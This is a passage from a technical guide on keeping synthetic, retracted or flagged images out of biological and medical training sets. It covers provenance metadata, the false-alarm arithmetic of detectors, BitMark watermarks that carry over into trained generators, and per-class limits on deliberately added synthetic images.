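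Images can also enter a model indirectly. Gu and colleagues started BioCLIP 2 from CLIP, a general model trained on web images, and mixed 26 million web images into the new training data so that the model would keep its general knowledge. Those images came from LAION-2B, part of a dataset published in 2022. A developer who repeated the method with newly collected web images would let in recent generated pictures, even after carefully checking the dates of the bird images.

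### What to store with each image

Some images will turn out to be false after the developer has downloaded them. To find them, the developer needs the source, upload date, flags and retraction status of every image. The table compares this list with the main metadata of the two corpora.

| Information | TreeOfLife-200M | BIOMEDICA |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier of the source record | Yes | Yes, the article's PubMed number |
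| Address or name of the image file | Yes | Yes |
| Licence | Yes | Yes |
| Date | No | Article's publication date |
| Flags or retraction status | No | No |
| Whether the image is synthetic | No | No |

Developers still use BIOMEDICA in this form. *Beyond Captions* (2026) builds a training set from it and gives a similar list of fields, which does not include retraction status.

Developers can use the identifiers to fill most of these gaps. Flagged iNaturalist records normally disappear from GBIF, so a developer using TreeOfLife-200M can look up each image's GBIF number in the current database and set aside any image whose record is gone. iNaturalist supplied about 135 million of the images, so this check would cover nearly two-thirds of the corpus. The AI flag was still new in the summer of 2026, so the 2024 snapshot can't reflect it.

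One GBIF number can cover several photographs of the same animal, but a flag applies to only one of them. The developer can use the image's web address to find the flagged photograph, or leave out the whole set.

For BIOMEDICA, the developer can compare the PubMed numbers with a current list of retractions. *BIOMEDICA* (2025), an earlier paper on the corpus, describes the file list that the corpus's makers used to download the articles. The list gave each article's file, citation, accession number, date, PubMed number and licence, but not whether it had been retracted. The paper cites PubMed Central's collection as of 2 July 2024, at most a few weeks before the retraction of the gout trial whose figure showed the wrong number of bones. If the makers downloaded the figures around then, the trial's figure could have entered the corpus as an ordinary anatomical drawing.

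BIOMEDICA's labels offer some protection against such drawings. Two clinicians and six scientists helped label groups of similar figures by type, so a developer who wants micrographs can leave out illustrations. This would probably remove both the gout figure and the rat figure, even if nobody noticed the mistakes in them. It wouldn't remove a faked western blot, which would carry the same label as an authentic one.

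PubMed Central's own files need a separate check, because the archive gives no notice when it removes an article from its download service. Users can detect a removal only by comparing inventories. The archive publishes a new inventory every day but keeps each one for 30 days, according to its *Cloud Service* page, so a developer should save the inventory on the day of the download and compare it with the latest one before each training run. Changed hashes in the articles' metadata can also reveal files that a journal has replaced. Comparing inventories will miss most retractions, because PubMed Central usually keeps retracted papers online.

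The developer should also record which version of the corpus each model used. The TreeOfLife-200M page does this for BioCLIP 2, so if someone finds a fake image years later, others can find out whether the model was trained on it. Lozano and colleagues made it possible to stream BIOMEDICA from the internet during training. People who do this need the record even more, because they may have no copy of their own to check.

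### What a filter removes

Suppose a developer has a million images, of which 1% are synthetic, and a detector with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate. The detector removes 9,500 of the 10,000 synthetic images and 49,500 of the 990,000 authentic ones. That leaves 500 synthetic images among 941,000, so contamination falls from 1% to about 0.05%. In general,

share still synthetic = p·(1 − s) / [p·(1 − s) + (1 − p)·(1 − f)]

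where p is the original synthetic share, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate.

| Synthetic share before | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Synthetic images removed | Authentic images removed | Synthetic share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 5% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 0.05% |
| 1% | 95% | 0.01% | 9,500 | 99 | 0.05% |
| 1% | 20% | 0.01% | 2,000 | 99 | 0.8% |
| 0.02% | 95% | 5% | 190 | 49,990 | 0.001% |

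The developer loses about five authentic images for every synthetic one removed in the first case, and about 263 in the last. When synthetic images are that rare, filtering would probably barely improve the training set's overall accuracy, and it would remove a twentieth of the authentic images.

The effect of losing a twentieth of the authentic images depends on which ones are lost. If the false alarms fell at random, a common species would hardly be affected, but the mangrove finch, with only eight pictures, would have about a one in three chance of losing at least one. False alarms tend to cluster, though. The X-ray detector that Shahriyar and colleagues built flagged 59% of the authentic images from a hospital collection it hadn't been trained on, so using it as a filter could have removed most of what a model might learn about that hospital's equipment.

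Images of unusual behaviour could be at similar risk. Vendrow and colleagues cite a study of rove beetles in which researchers reviewed about 48,000 observations to find 159 that showed predation. A filter that removed 5% of images at random would remove about eight of these. If it flagged them at the same rate as the unfamiliar X-rays, it would remove about 94. There seems to be no published test of whether detectors flag rare behaviours, juveniles or deformities more often than typical animals, but a developer can check this by comparing the share of images removed for each species, source and type of picture.

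Other filters already carry this risk. To remove citizen-science records that combined several species under one name, the TreeOfLife-200M team used the original BioCLIP model to measure how similar the photographs in each record were, and discarded the least similar 5%. This should catch a duck and a swan filed together. It might also discard a caterpillar and the moth it became, if BioCLIP hadn't learned that they were the same species. The new model would then be trained without an example that could have corrected the old one's mistake.

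Developers don't always need to discard the whole image. The makers' filter for human faces had removed about 10,000 pictures of fish, which they later recovered by cropping each one to the fish. If a detector flags a picture of a rare species, an expert can examine it or the developer can ask for the original, but this isn't worth the effort for a common species such as the robin.

Accuracy after filtering can also be misleading. Gavrilov and colleagues cleaned photographs of similar-looking plants with their quality filter, ran existing species classifiers on them, and concluded that image quality significantly affects reliability. This helps in deciding which photographs to give a classifier, but it doesn't show that training on filtered images produces a better one. To find out, a developer would need to train one model on the filtered images and another on all the images, then test both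 on authentic photographs that haven't been filtered. If the filter also removes odd-looking pictures from the test set, the test won't show whether the model has become worse at classifying them.

The developer should run the detector before shrinking the images, because shrinking can weaken a watermark or the faint traces that detectors rely on. TreeOfLife-200M's software shrinks large images to at most 720 pixels on the longest side as it downloads them.

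### Watermarks that pass into a trained model

Most watermarks help a developer find generated images before training. Some, which researchers call "radioactive", can also show that an image generator was trained on watermarked images, because the watermark reappears in its output.

*BitMark for Infinity* (Kerner, Meintz and colleagues, 2025) describes a watermark for Infinity, a generator that builds a picture as a long string of bits, starting with a coarse version and adding finer detail. BitMark divides all bit sequences of a certain short length into a green list and a red list. Before choosing each bit, Infinity calculates scores for 0 and 1, and BitMark adds a small bonus, δ, to the score of whichever value would complete a green sequence.

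With the bonus of 2 that the researchers chose, a bit with an even chance of either value takes the green one 88% of the time. If Infinity gives the green value a chance of 0.25%, the bonus raises that chance to only 1.8%. The mark therefore mostly changes bits that make little difference to the picture.

To look for the mark, software converts a picture back into bits and counts the green sequences. About half should be green in an unmarked picture. If C of T sequences are green, the score is

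z = (C − T/2) / √(T/4)

In one test, 57.6% of the sequences in marked pictures were green. With 10,000 sequences, that would give a z-score of about 15. By the usual statistics, an unmarked picture should score above 2.3 only 1% of the time, but in one of the researchers' tests the threshold had to be 6.8 to keep false alarms at 1%. Anyone using the method should therefore set the threshold with real images.

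To test whether the mark passes from one model to another, the researchers made 1,000 marked pictures and further trained two existing generators on them. With its false-alarm rate set to 1%, the detector found the mark in 99.7% of new pictures from another copy of Infinity and 98.9% of those from Stable Diffusion 2.1, which works differently. According to Kerner and colleagues, earlier watermarks for diffusion models generally don't carry over like this.

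Every image in that extra training carried the mark. The experiment doesn't show whether the mark would survive if only one training image in 100 had it, or if the developer trained a generator from scratch, which the researchers considered too expensive to test. A generator without the mark may therefore still have learned from some marked images.

BitMark's owner can use it to remove the generator's own output from a new training set. The check takes less than half a second per picture, so a million pictures would take at most about six days on one machine. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it would also remove up to 10,000 authentic pictures, which Kerner and colleagues consider acceptable for very large models. In a collection with only eight pictures of a finch, a person should look at the flagged pictures before removing them.

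The owner can also use the mark to test somebody else's generator by having it make a few hundred pictures. If nearly all of them carry the mark, that generator was almost certainly trained on the owner's output, or on the output of another model that was. The test doesn't identify which training pictures were marked, and it can't be used on a species classifier such as BioCLIP 2, because a classifier doesn't make pictures.

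The method depends on keeping the lists and part of the model secret, so outsiders can't run either check, and a museum would have to ask the owner. BitMark also marks only Infinity's pictures, so it can't find pictures from ChatGPT or Gemini unless their makers adopt something similar.

Rotation is a particular problem for scientific pictures. The detector found 99.9% of marks after rotations of up to 20 degrees in either direction, but only about 20% after rotations of up to 180 degrees. Software can straighten a landscape before checking for a mark, but it can't easily do the same for a slice of tissue under a microscope, which has no obvious right way up.

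### Adding synthetic images on purpose

A developer may also want to add labelled synthetic images, either because a class has too few real ones or because patients' scans are private. The evidence that this helps with rare classes is mixed. Hataya and colleagues found that pictures from Stable Diffusion made their classifier more accurate when real photographs were scarce, though extra real photographs helped more. With generated chest X-rays, He and colleagues found no consistent improvement.

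One possible reason for the difference is that Stable Diffusion had been trained on a huge number of web images, so it could add information about elephants that wasn't in the small training set. A generator trained only on the developer's own images can rearrange what they contain, but it has no other source for the signs of a rare disease. For the mangrove finch, it would be safer to use synthetic images to vary the background or the light than to generate more examples of its bill.

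Privacy is a separate benefit, because a hospital might be able to share generated scans when it can't share real ones. But a generator trained on few images may copy them, as Shi and colleagues found with about a thousand photographs. A hospital with a few hundred scans of a rare disease could release a near-copy of a real patient's scan labeled "synthetic".

Shi and colleagues measured copying by averaging the distance from each generated picture to the most similar training picture. A hospital should also check the smallest distances, because one copied scan among 1,000 would hardly change the average but would still expose a patient's scan.

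Any test of whether synthetic images help should use only real images, and the developer should set these aside before training the generator. Otherwise the generator may learn from the test images and pass versions of them into the training set. Gu and colleagues removed near-duplicates of their test images from TreeOfLife-200M by comparing visual patterns, but a new picture of the same patient's disease could pass such a check.

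The developer also needs to limit the synthetic share. Xie and Hu conclude that a safe limit depends on the task. They also note that performance on rare cases tends to fall early, so it is a good warning sign to watch as the share rises. The limit should apply to each class as well as to the whole corpus. Eighty synthetic pictures would be a negligible addition to TreeOfLife-200M, but if they all showed the mangrove finch, they would make up 91% of that species' pictures.

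A developer could keep synthetic images to a fixed share of each training batch, however many were available. BioCLIP 2's training used this method for general web images. Each batch contained 69,312 pictures of organisms and 8,192 web images, so the web images always made up about 11%.

If the developer releases the corpus, every synthetic image should keep its label in a machine-readable field, along with the generator's name and version and the identifiers of any real images it was based on. Then, if a hospital withdraws a patient's scan or a museum finds that a photograph is false, the developer can also remove the images made from it.
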